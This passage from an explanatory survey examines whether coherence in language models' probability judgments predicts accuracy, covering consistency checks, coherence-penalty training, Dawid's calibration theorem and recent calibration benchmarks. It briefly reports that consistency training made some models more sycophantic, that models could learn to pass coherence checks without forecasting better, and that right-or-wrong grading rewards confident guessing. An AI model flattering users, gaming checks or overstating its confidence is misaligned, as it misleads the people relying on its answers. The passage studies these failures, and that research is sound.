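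$$\text{persistent residual} = \sqrt{\text{mean of } \bar r^{\,2} - \sigma^2/3},$$

where $\bar r$ is a question's average residual over the three wordings. If the quantity under the root is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Error of direct answer | Rank correlation of residual and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
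| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The persistent residual gives extra weight to large misses, which is why DeepSeek's persistent residual is higher than its mean residual. It is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but most of GLM's comes from instability, which asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce. Gemini's judgments conflict however the question is worded, and the direction of the conflict varies between questions, so no fixed correction would remove it.

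The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, so the comparison between models shows no sign of Thorstad's tradeoff. Coherence did not require longer reasoning either. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, answers with longer reasoning were no more or less coherent. But these models, like Jev and Qwen, differ in much more than coherence.

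Question difficulty may explain part of the correlation within each model, because hard questions can produce both conflicting answers and wrong ones without either causing the other. On the diagnosis and news-source questions that stated every number, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. On the multi-part claims described only in words, Gemini's mean residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80.

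### How much of the link is arithmetic

Another part of the correlation is guaranteed. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so a large gap between them means that at least one is far from the truth. In log-odds,

$$|r| \le \text{error of the direct answer} + \text{error of } D.$$

Suppose a model gives the textile plant a 0.60 chance of closing when asked directly, but its component probabilities imply 0.30. The gap between the two answers is 1.25 in log-odds. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 1.25, so one of them must be at least 0.62. If the true probability is 0.307, the direct answer is off by 1.22 and the implied answer by 0.03.

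Now suppose the direct answer and the parts both give 0.60. The gap is zero, but both answers are off by 1.22, and they could agree exactly however large that error was.

The arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error if the two errors were independent and followed bell curves of the same width. Potash's correlations range from 0.40 to 0.62. Much of that correlation would be expected even if coherence had no influence on accuracy.

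The gap can still be useful as a warning. Depending on the model, direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less. A user can compute the gap without knowing the truth and check answers with a large gap by other means.

But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers were far apart, the one built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all questions, no model's parts gave the better answer more than 49% of the time. Replacing direct answers with the ones built from the parts would have lowered the average error for only three models, and by at most 0.07.

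### Forecasts of real events

Potash could calculate the right answers because he invented the situations. For real forecasts, the right answer may not be known for years, which is the main practical reason to hope that coherence indicates accuracy. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking a system's answers against one another when nobody can check them against the truth. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple checks such as negation.

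In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such checks predict accuracy. They took 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All were about events whose outcomes became known after the models were trained but before the study. They used these to build sets of related questions for ten checks, then put each question separately to forecasters based on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

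To put all ten checks on one scale, the researchers calculated the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by trading against the forecasts, in a market where moving a price earns or loses money according to the logarithmic score. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, and they counted any profit of at least that size as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions.

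They then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| "A", times "B given A", equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
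| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best check predicts accuracy very well, but others hardly predict it at all. The check based on the law of total probability, which Potash's test relies on, is among the weakest here, although its correlation with accuracy on the market questions was much higher (0.77) under a second measure of inconsistency. With ten checks, two measures and a small group of forecasters, some of the high correlations could be due to chance.

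General ability could also explain part of the pattern, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. Consistency was only slightly more strongly correlated with Brier scores.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a tighter relationship between coherence and accuracy in newer models. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined. An arbitrageur could buy bets on the separate ranges and sell a bet on the combined one. With a third of a dollar staked on each bet, the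 arbitrageur gains $(0.8167 - 0.7833)/3$, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The rank correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence corresponded to a small difference in accuracy. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, and remembering an outcome would make a model both accurate and coherent.

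Andrews and Sarkar's other experiments suggest that being easily swayed is another shared cause of incoherence and inaccuracy. They added irrelevant notes to the prompt, and one of the most harmful was a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If a note like this pulls every answer part of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities given for an event and its complement will sum to more than 1, and the answers will also be less accurate on average.

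Training a model for accuracy can also make it more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting questions, rewarding correct answers and good Brier scores but not consistency. On Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, applied to events up to 2028, the model still improved by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the second measure.

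That result is unsurprising, because a forecaster who always gave the true probabilities would be coherent. But coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Correlations across forecasters can't show whether making one of them more coherent would make it more accurate. Testing that requires changing a forecaster's coherence and measuring the effect on its accuracy.

### Making a system more coherent

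The simplest intervention adjusts a model's answers without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini a question along with its negation or a paraphrase, then replaces the answers with the consistent ones that an arbitrageur would bet on. Some versions applied this procedure to their own output up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The accuracy theorem guarantees that the combined score on the related questions improves, but not that each answer does.

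Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, moved a small model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same question in two ways.

The alternative is to train the model, but Dragonevskiy argues that standard training on text can itself reward incoherence. Suppose half of all texts assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80% of the texts asserting it are formal in style, compared with 20% of those denying it. The best possible text predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. Both probabilities are correct for the texts, but a user who asks the same question in both styles gets two different answers about the same claim, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change this.

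Training for coherence is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty, which can be calculated from the model's answers alone. Andrews presents the penalty as a complement to other training signals.

Dragonevskiy tried the penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A control group learned only to answer factual yes-or-no questions. Training for the second group added a penalty for any profit that a trader could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. In the table, incoherence is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation.

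| Experiment | Training | Incoherence | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 runs each) | Facts only | 0.331 | 86.2% |
| First (4 runs each) | Facts and coherence | 0.003 | 78.9% |
| Second (10 runs each) | Facts only | 0.282 | 83.2% |
| Second (10 runs each) | Facts, coherence and Brier score | 0.0015 | 84.8% |

In the first experiment, some runs gained coherence but lost accuracy. Two of the four penalized runs collapsed and did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that a model could collapse by giving every statement 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Both satisfy the penalty perfectly. One of the other runs became coherent and stayed about as accurate as the control group, so coherence didn't have to reduce accuracy.

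The second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, and used a weaker coherence penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability set in advance. Average accuracy was 1.6 percentage points above the control group's, less than the typical variation between runs. Even if the gain is real, it may come from the Brier penalty, which teaches the model which statements are true, rather than the coherence penalty. In a similar experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, accuracy was 82.2% with the two penalties and 77.6% without them, but the Brier penalty may explain that difference too.

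Dragonevskiy also trained models with the Brier penalty and no trader. This cut incoherence between statements and their negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but didn't reduce disagreement between question formats, so at least the improvement across formats came from the trader. Comparing the accuracy of these models with that of models trained with both penalties would isolate the effect of coherence on accuracy.

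So far, training has made small models far more coherent without clearly reducing their accuracy, provided they also learn from the truth. This counts against a strict tradeoff between the two, at least on simple factual questions. There is much less evidence that coherence itself made the models more accurate.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a clearer success with another kind of consistency. They trained models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour agreed with that behaviour. In one task, a model imitated biased random processes and then reported the bias. After training, its reports accounted for 64% of the variation in the measured bias, up from 24%, which was as good as training on the correct answers. But here agreement makes the descriptions accurate, because they are compared with the very behaviour they describe. Agreement between two forecasts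 of the same election doesn't make either accurate, because neither need contain any information about who will win.

Consistency training can also spread a fault. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which such training made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The paper argues for consistency training as a general method, but recommends combining it with training on correct data to rule out trivial solutions.

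### When agreement stops being a warning

Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, depends on whether coherence goes with accuracy. As Potash describes it, the system has no goals of its own and contains a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can consider several possible explanations of the evidence, estimate the probability of each explanation and of the answer given each, and take the weighted average. LawZero's training objective penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities of the explanations, and a well-trained Predictor should give the same answer both ways.

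The penalty alone couldn't make the Predictor accurate. In LawZero's design, however, the full objective is smallest only when the Predictor's probabilities are those that Bayes' rule gives on the training data. The design therefore relies on the combination that worked in Dragonevskiy's second experiment, but at a far larger scale and for statements that nobody may be able to check.

Potash's results indicate that such training has to fix persistent conflicts among a model's judgments. If a system builds its answers from the judgments of a model like Gemini, asking the model many times will average out the noise but leave these conflicts. His seven models had no such training, though, so we can't tell from them how well it works.

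Successful training would also change what a small gap means. In an ordinary model, a gap between the direct answer and the parts sets a minimum for the combined error. Training the gap away removes that minimum without necessarily reducing the error. In the textile plant example, the direct question gave 0.60 and the parts gave 0.30. The model could learn to give 0.30 both times or 0.60 both times. Either would close the gap, but the error would be 0.03 in one case and 1.22 in the other. If Haiku learned to match its direct answers to its parts, it would usually move away from the better answer on the questions where the two are now far apart.

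Something similar can happen without any coherence training. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B had almost no incoherence on most of his checks, but it also gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, including statements about invented people and places. A model that is always certain can pass many coherence checks whether or not its answers are correct.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest training it against an opponent that searches for questions on which the model will be inconsistent. Dragonevskiy built a small opponent like this, which had to find real opportunities for profit among decoys. By the end of training, it placed 75% of its bets on real opportunities, up from about 50%.

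Another safeguard is to keep some checks out of training. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, incoherence also fell on an untrained check of whether the models treated "larger than" as transitive, from 0.0036 to 0.0015, so the models had learned more than the two patterns they trained on. But a coherent set of false beliefs would pass such checks too. To find out whether a gap still indicates error after training, researchers would have to repeat Potash's measurement on the trained system, using questions whose answers they know and the system doesn't.

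## Testing calibration and what a good result shows

Researchers can check coherence from a system's answers alone, but they have to check calibration by counting how often those answers turn out true. A proof can't replace this count, because the answers don't determine its result.

Comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies can show whether forecasters are calibrated, but not whether they ought to be. The usual argument that they ought to be treats calibration as a means to good decisions, since people who take a probability at face value will often decide badly if it doesn't match the frequencies. But those people need more from a forecast than calibration.

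### Calibration and resolution

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Cora gives rain a 30% chance every day. Dan gives it 90% on each of the 30 rainy days and 10% on each of the 70 dry ones. Cora is perfectly calibrated. Dan isn't, since it rained on all of his 90% days and none of his 10% days, but his forecasts are far more useful.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that explain this. Group the days by forecast. Let $n_k$ be the number of days with forecast $p_k$, $\bar x_k$ the share of those days on which it rained, and $\bar x$ the share of all $n$ days on which it rained. Then

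$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar x_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (\bar x_k - \bar x)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar x (1 - \bar x)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones, and it lowers the penalty. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

| | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
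| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Miscalibration is also easier to repair. A listener who knows Dan's record can read his 90% as "rain" and his 10% as "dry" and never be wrong. Cora's forecasts can't be corrected this way, because they contain no information about which days will be wet.

Adding coherence to calibration doesn't guarantee any resolution either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, exactly one of three labels was right for each item. They point out that a system could pass all their coherence checks by always answering 1/3 when asked whether a label was right and 2/3 when asked whether it was wrong. Such a system wouldn't need to read the items, and it would also be perfectly calibrated, since exactly a third of the statements that a label is right are true, as are two thirds of the statements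 that a label is wrong.

### What a coherent forecaster must believe about her record

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. His forecaster gives a probability each evening that it will rain the next day. She knows the weather on all previous days and derives her forecasts from one coherent set of credences by Bayes' rule. For any rule that picks out infinitely many days using only what she knows the evening before, such as "days she gives about 30%" or "days after rain", she must be certain that her average forecast on those days will converge to the share of them with rain.

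The reason is that she never expects to err in a particular direction. If her probability of rain is 0.3, she expects the outcome minus the forecast to be $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times (-0.3) = 0$. The same holds every day, given everything she has seen so far. She therefore expects her errors to average out over a long enough time.

This confidence can be absurd. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that for years 80% of the maxima are above it. She gave each maximum an even chance of being above her figure, whatever had happened before, so she must regard her record as extraordinary luck and give the next maximum an even chance too. Dawid argues that she is being incoherent if she corrects her forecasts in light of the record. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so he finds it troubling that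 coherence requires her to rule out lasting miscalibration altogether, and he doubts that coherence applies universally.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. To have the credences the theorem assumes, a forecaster must have worked out in advance how she would respond to every possible observation and every new theory of the weather. If she had done that, her forecasts would already include her response to a bad record. Nobody can do it, so actual forecasters have only approximations of such credences and good reason to revise them.

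The difficulty also disappears, according to Dawid, if the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system only while it seems to be working, and they modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with what happens. Likewise, a language model's developers can check its forecasts against outcomes and retrain it, even if the model's own probabilities imply that it is well calibrated. Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could instead build the correction into her own credences, so that she would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that this is impossible.

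Dawid's theorem also requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before she makes the next forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens when she doesn't. If she regards the events as interchangeable, she expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. For example, a historian might think a chronicle is 70% likely to be genuine, and know that 100 statements taken from it are all true if it is genuine and all false if it is forged. She should give each statement a probability of 0.7, which is coherent, but she is certain to be miscalibrated because either all the statements are true or none are.

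Like the historian, language models usually answer test questions without learning the results, so a single mistaken assumption could affect hundreds of answers. Poor calibration on such a test is therefore not evidence that a model is incoherent.

### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about what causes them. *Calibeating*, a later paper, calls the result "classic and surprising".

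She has to randomize. If her forecasts followed a fixed rule, it might rain on every day she gave rain less than a 50% chance and on no other days. The theorem allows the weather to depend on her past forecasts and even on the odds she uses to randomize, but not on the outcome of today's draw.

A simpler proof that Foster published later shows how she can do it. She divides the range from 0 to 100% into narrow bands and records how often it has rained on the days she forecast each one. If the frequency for some band lies within the band, she forecasts that band. Otherwise every band has had either too much rain or too little. The lowest band can't have had too little and the highest can't have had too much, so there must be two neighbouring bands where the lower has had too much and the upper too little. She picks one of these two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. Rain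 would increase the lower band's error or reduce the upper band's, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit cancel whether or not it rains, and over time the errors become negligible relative to the number of days.

So a long record of good calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the weather. But the method needs regular feedback, so a language model that answers a set of questions without learning the results can't use it. If such a model gives varied probabilities and is calibrated on questions of varied difficulty, it has some information about which of its answers are right.

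### Calibration as a justification

Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, tried to derive coherence from calibration. He holds that we should be able to tell, when someone forms an opinion, whether it is reasonable, but that only later events can vindicate it. On his account, events vindicate a forecaster if she turns out to be calibrated, and an opinion is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. His argument resembles the Dutch book argument, with calibration in place of avoiding losses.

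The argument needs a strict version of calibration. Van Fraassen describes someone who, on each of 100 days, gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. Suppose these happen on 0, 50 and 60 of the days. Of the 200 statements given a probability of 30%, 60 are true, so this person seems perfectly calibrated. But giving "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow" is incoherent. Checking calibration separately for each question exposes the problem in this case.

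In other cases we have to group the days more finely, by the forecaster's full set of answers. Within each group, the frequencies obey the rules of probability. On days when she gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the frequencies of rain and no rain must sum to 1, so her forecasts can't both match them. Only coherent forecasts can be perfectly calibrated in this strict sense.

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration does little to justify a forecaster's opinions. In the long run, by Dawid's theorem, every coherent forecaster is certain of her own calibration, so the prospect of calibration gives her no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, aiming for it can lead her to hide what she knows. For example, a forecaster might give rain a 90% chance tomorrow and a 10% chance the day after, and regard the two as independent. If she announces those numbers,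 her expected miscalibration is 0.09, because each forecast is in its own group, where the frequency of rain can only be 0 or 1. If she announces 50% for both days, her expected miscalibration falls to 0.045, since exactly one of the days will probably be wet. But her expected Brier score, for which lower is better, rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

The two arguments are compatible. Van Fraassen uses the mere possibility of calibration to rule out incoherent opinions, while Seidenfeld objects to using calibration to choose among coherent ones or to reward forecasters.

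### Measuring calibration error in a language model

For language models, researchers usually compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. The most common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\bar p_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ of right answers, the error is

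$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|.$$

Measured calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a model is 81% confident in 100 answers, of which 71 are right, and 89% confident in another 100, of which 99 are right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Their average confidence is 85% and 85% of them are right, so the measured error is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the error is 0.10. Very narrow bins can show error even when a model is perfectly calibrated, because each contains few answers. If such a model gives only ten answers at 70%, the share that are right will typically differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points by chance. The Brier score needs no bins, but it depends on resolution and question difficulty as well as calibration.

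The choice of questions can matter even more. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly miscalibrated on part of it. Their example is the set of questions the model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high. This test is unfair because it selects questions by their outcome, which Dawid's theorem expressly excludes. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam has a milder form of this problem. Its creators kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly, so even a calibrated model would tend to look overconfident on them.

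A fair test selects questions by something known in advance. Dawid describes a forecaster who treats successive days as independent and bases her probability of rain on the share of wet days so far. In a climate where wet days cluster, she will look calibrated over all days, but after a wet day it will rain more often than she predicts. Similarly, a medical model may be calibrated over all patients but overconfident about children.

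Researchers also need to decide which answers are right. If a grader marks a tenth of a model's right answers as wrong, a calibrated model will seem right on only 81% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Santilli, Xiong and colleagues, in *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks*, found that published results on model uncertainty often can't be compared and sometimes conflict because researchers make such decisions differently.

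### Results for recent models

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that further training on human feedback had worsened that model's calibration.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, which newer ones have since replaced, 200 multiple-choice questions and had them write down their confidence. Some questions were sums or puzzles about objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that a model had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always writes 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1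 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat these scores as a measure of calibration, but similar scores can have different causes. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had written 82.7% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated with a score of 0.143, so variation in its confidence gained it 0.040. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, and the same calculation gives 0.208, so variation in her or his confidence gained 0.103. Gemini knew more of the answers, while the volunteer was better at telling which answers were right. The reverse can also happen: *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that well-calibrated models may still be poor at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

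Models can be much worse at predicting their own success on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed some that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9.

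| Probability given | Conjectures | Average probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. Under Murphy's decomposition, most of the score comes from miscalibration, which contributes about 0.267, while uncertainty adds 0.093 and resolution subtracts only 0.010. Khaitan and colleagues emphasize that the probabilities still ranked the conjectures usefully, since a conjecture the model settled had a higher probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. But with so few successes, luck alone would produce a resolution of about 0.004.

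The model's ranking is enough for some decisions but not others. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only 17 would do well to try those 17. But suppose she is deciding whether to try any at all, and each attempt takes effort worth 30% of a solution. If she relied on the model's probabilities, she would try all 87, putting in effort worth about 26 solutions to get 9.

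The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems may have exaggerated the overconfidence. The model proposed only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more. If its estimates contain random errors, this favours conjectures whose chances it overestimated. How they counted successes made less difference. Two of the model's answers were correct only because its versions of the problems omitted a condition, but counting every answer on the original list would have raised the success rate to just 13%.

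### Forecasting real events

ForecastBench, a continuing competition, asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November 2026.

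The superforecasters last made forecasts for the comparison in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute agrees that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

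These results measure accuracy and are only weak evidence about calibration. The miscalibration term can't be larger than the Brier score, since resolution can't exceed uncertainty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the best AI system's Brier score on market questions at about 0.059 that spring, and the superforecasters' at 0.039. A score of 0.059 is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with forecasts that typically differ from the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points.

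A good score on market questions also doesn't show where a system's information comes from. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and a system that repeats this price will be well calibrated if the market is. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

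### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much of models' overconfidence comes from the way developers grade them. Learning to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, they argue, because training can easily correct a systematic mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. But developers then grade the finished model on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will score higher on these tests than one that says when it doesn't know.

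Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

Ordinary grading doesn't penalize a model for guessing and saying it is only 10% sure, but it doesn't reward the stated confidence either. Developers who choose among models by their test scores therefore have little reason to keep the one that reports its confidence honestly. The Brier score rewards honest confidence reports at every threshold at once. ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score and counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so the average penalty for declining to answer is 0.1875, compared with 1 for being certain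 and wrong.

### Calibration error and coherence

Training or prompting that improves calibration does not necessarily improve coherence. Li and colleagues cite Matta and colleagues as finding that violations of the probability rules can remain unchanged when calibration error falls, but the experiments gave more mixed results.

Matta and colleagues asked a model each question 16 times and took the share of matching answers as its confidence. To test coherence, they used two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" They multiplied the model's confidence in the right answer to the first step by its confidence in the second step given that answer, then compared the product with its confidence on the whole question.

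| Change to the model | Calibration error | Gap on two-step questions | Sensitivity to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking LLaMA-3-8B to reason step by step | 0.271 → 0.212 | 0.244 → 0.144 | 0.498 → 0.488 |
| Training Llama-3.1-70B further on human feedback | 0.365 → 0.325 | 15% worse | not given |

Calibration error fell in both cases, but the gap shrank in one and grew in the other. Only sensitivity to rewording, which Matta and colleagues classify separately from the probability rules, stayed about the same. Each comparison used only 200 questions per task.

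Another problem with the two-step test is that a coherent model can fail it. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Smith directed the film and certain that Smith is married to Jones, so it is 95% confident in "Jones". In fact Brown directed it. The model gives Brown 5% and is 20% confident about whom Brown married. The test multiplies these to get 0.01 and records a gap of 0.94. But the law of total probability sums over every possible director, and the test includes only the true one. The gap can therefore grow because a model is confidently wrong, and step-by-step reasoning may have reduced it by correcting mistakes.

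The same problem affects a result from Matta and colleagues, who found that 31% of the time a Qwen model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question. They call this a violation of the probability rules, but it is reasonable for a model's confidence to fall when it learns that Brown directed the film.

Improving calibration can create incoherence. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2. A developer tests the model only on positively worded statements and finds that those given 0.8 are true 60% of the time and those given 0.2 are true 20% of the time. If she corrects the model's probabilities to match, it will give the statement 0.6 and its negation 0.2, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1. She can avoid this by including the negation of every statement when she works out the correction. The statements given 0.2 are then exactly the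 negations of those given 0.8, so the two corrected probabilities must sum to 1.

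## Testing Bayesian updating in trained models and simulated agents

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and reads a newspaper report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, so its credence becomes 0.67. After three independent reports of this kind, the odds are 8:1 and its credence is 0.89. But if three newspapers have printed the same news agency story, the second and third copies add no evidence, so its credence should stay at 0.67.

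An agent who doesn't know about the agency and assumes that the reports are independent reaches a probability of 0.89 by following Bayes' rule perfectly. Two thirds of the claims with this kind of support are true, so her average penalty is 0.272. Another agent who made the same false assumption but broke the rule by giving each report only a third of its weight in log-odds would reach 0.67 and have a lower average penalty, 0.222.

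The expected-accuracy proof supports Bayes' rule only relative to the agent's own assumptions, which may be wrong. Whether an agent's answer is right therefore doesn't show whether it followed the rule. Researchers can compare a system's new credences with those that follow from its own assumptions or from the correct ones.

### Comparing models with their own assumptions

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made the comparison with a model's own assumptions. In one of their items, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They read off the model's probability for each author before the evidence, its probability for each author after it, and its probability for the evidence given each author. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$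 and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}.$$

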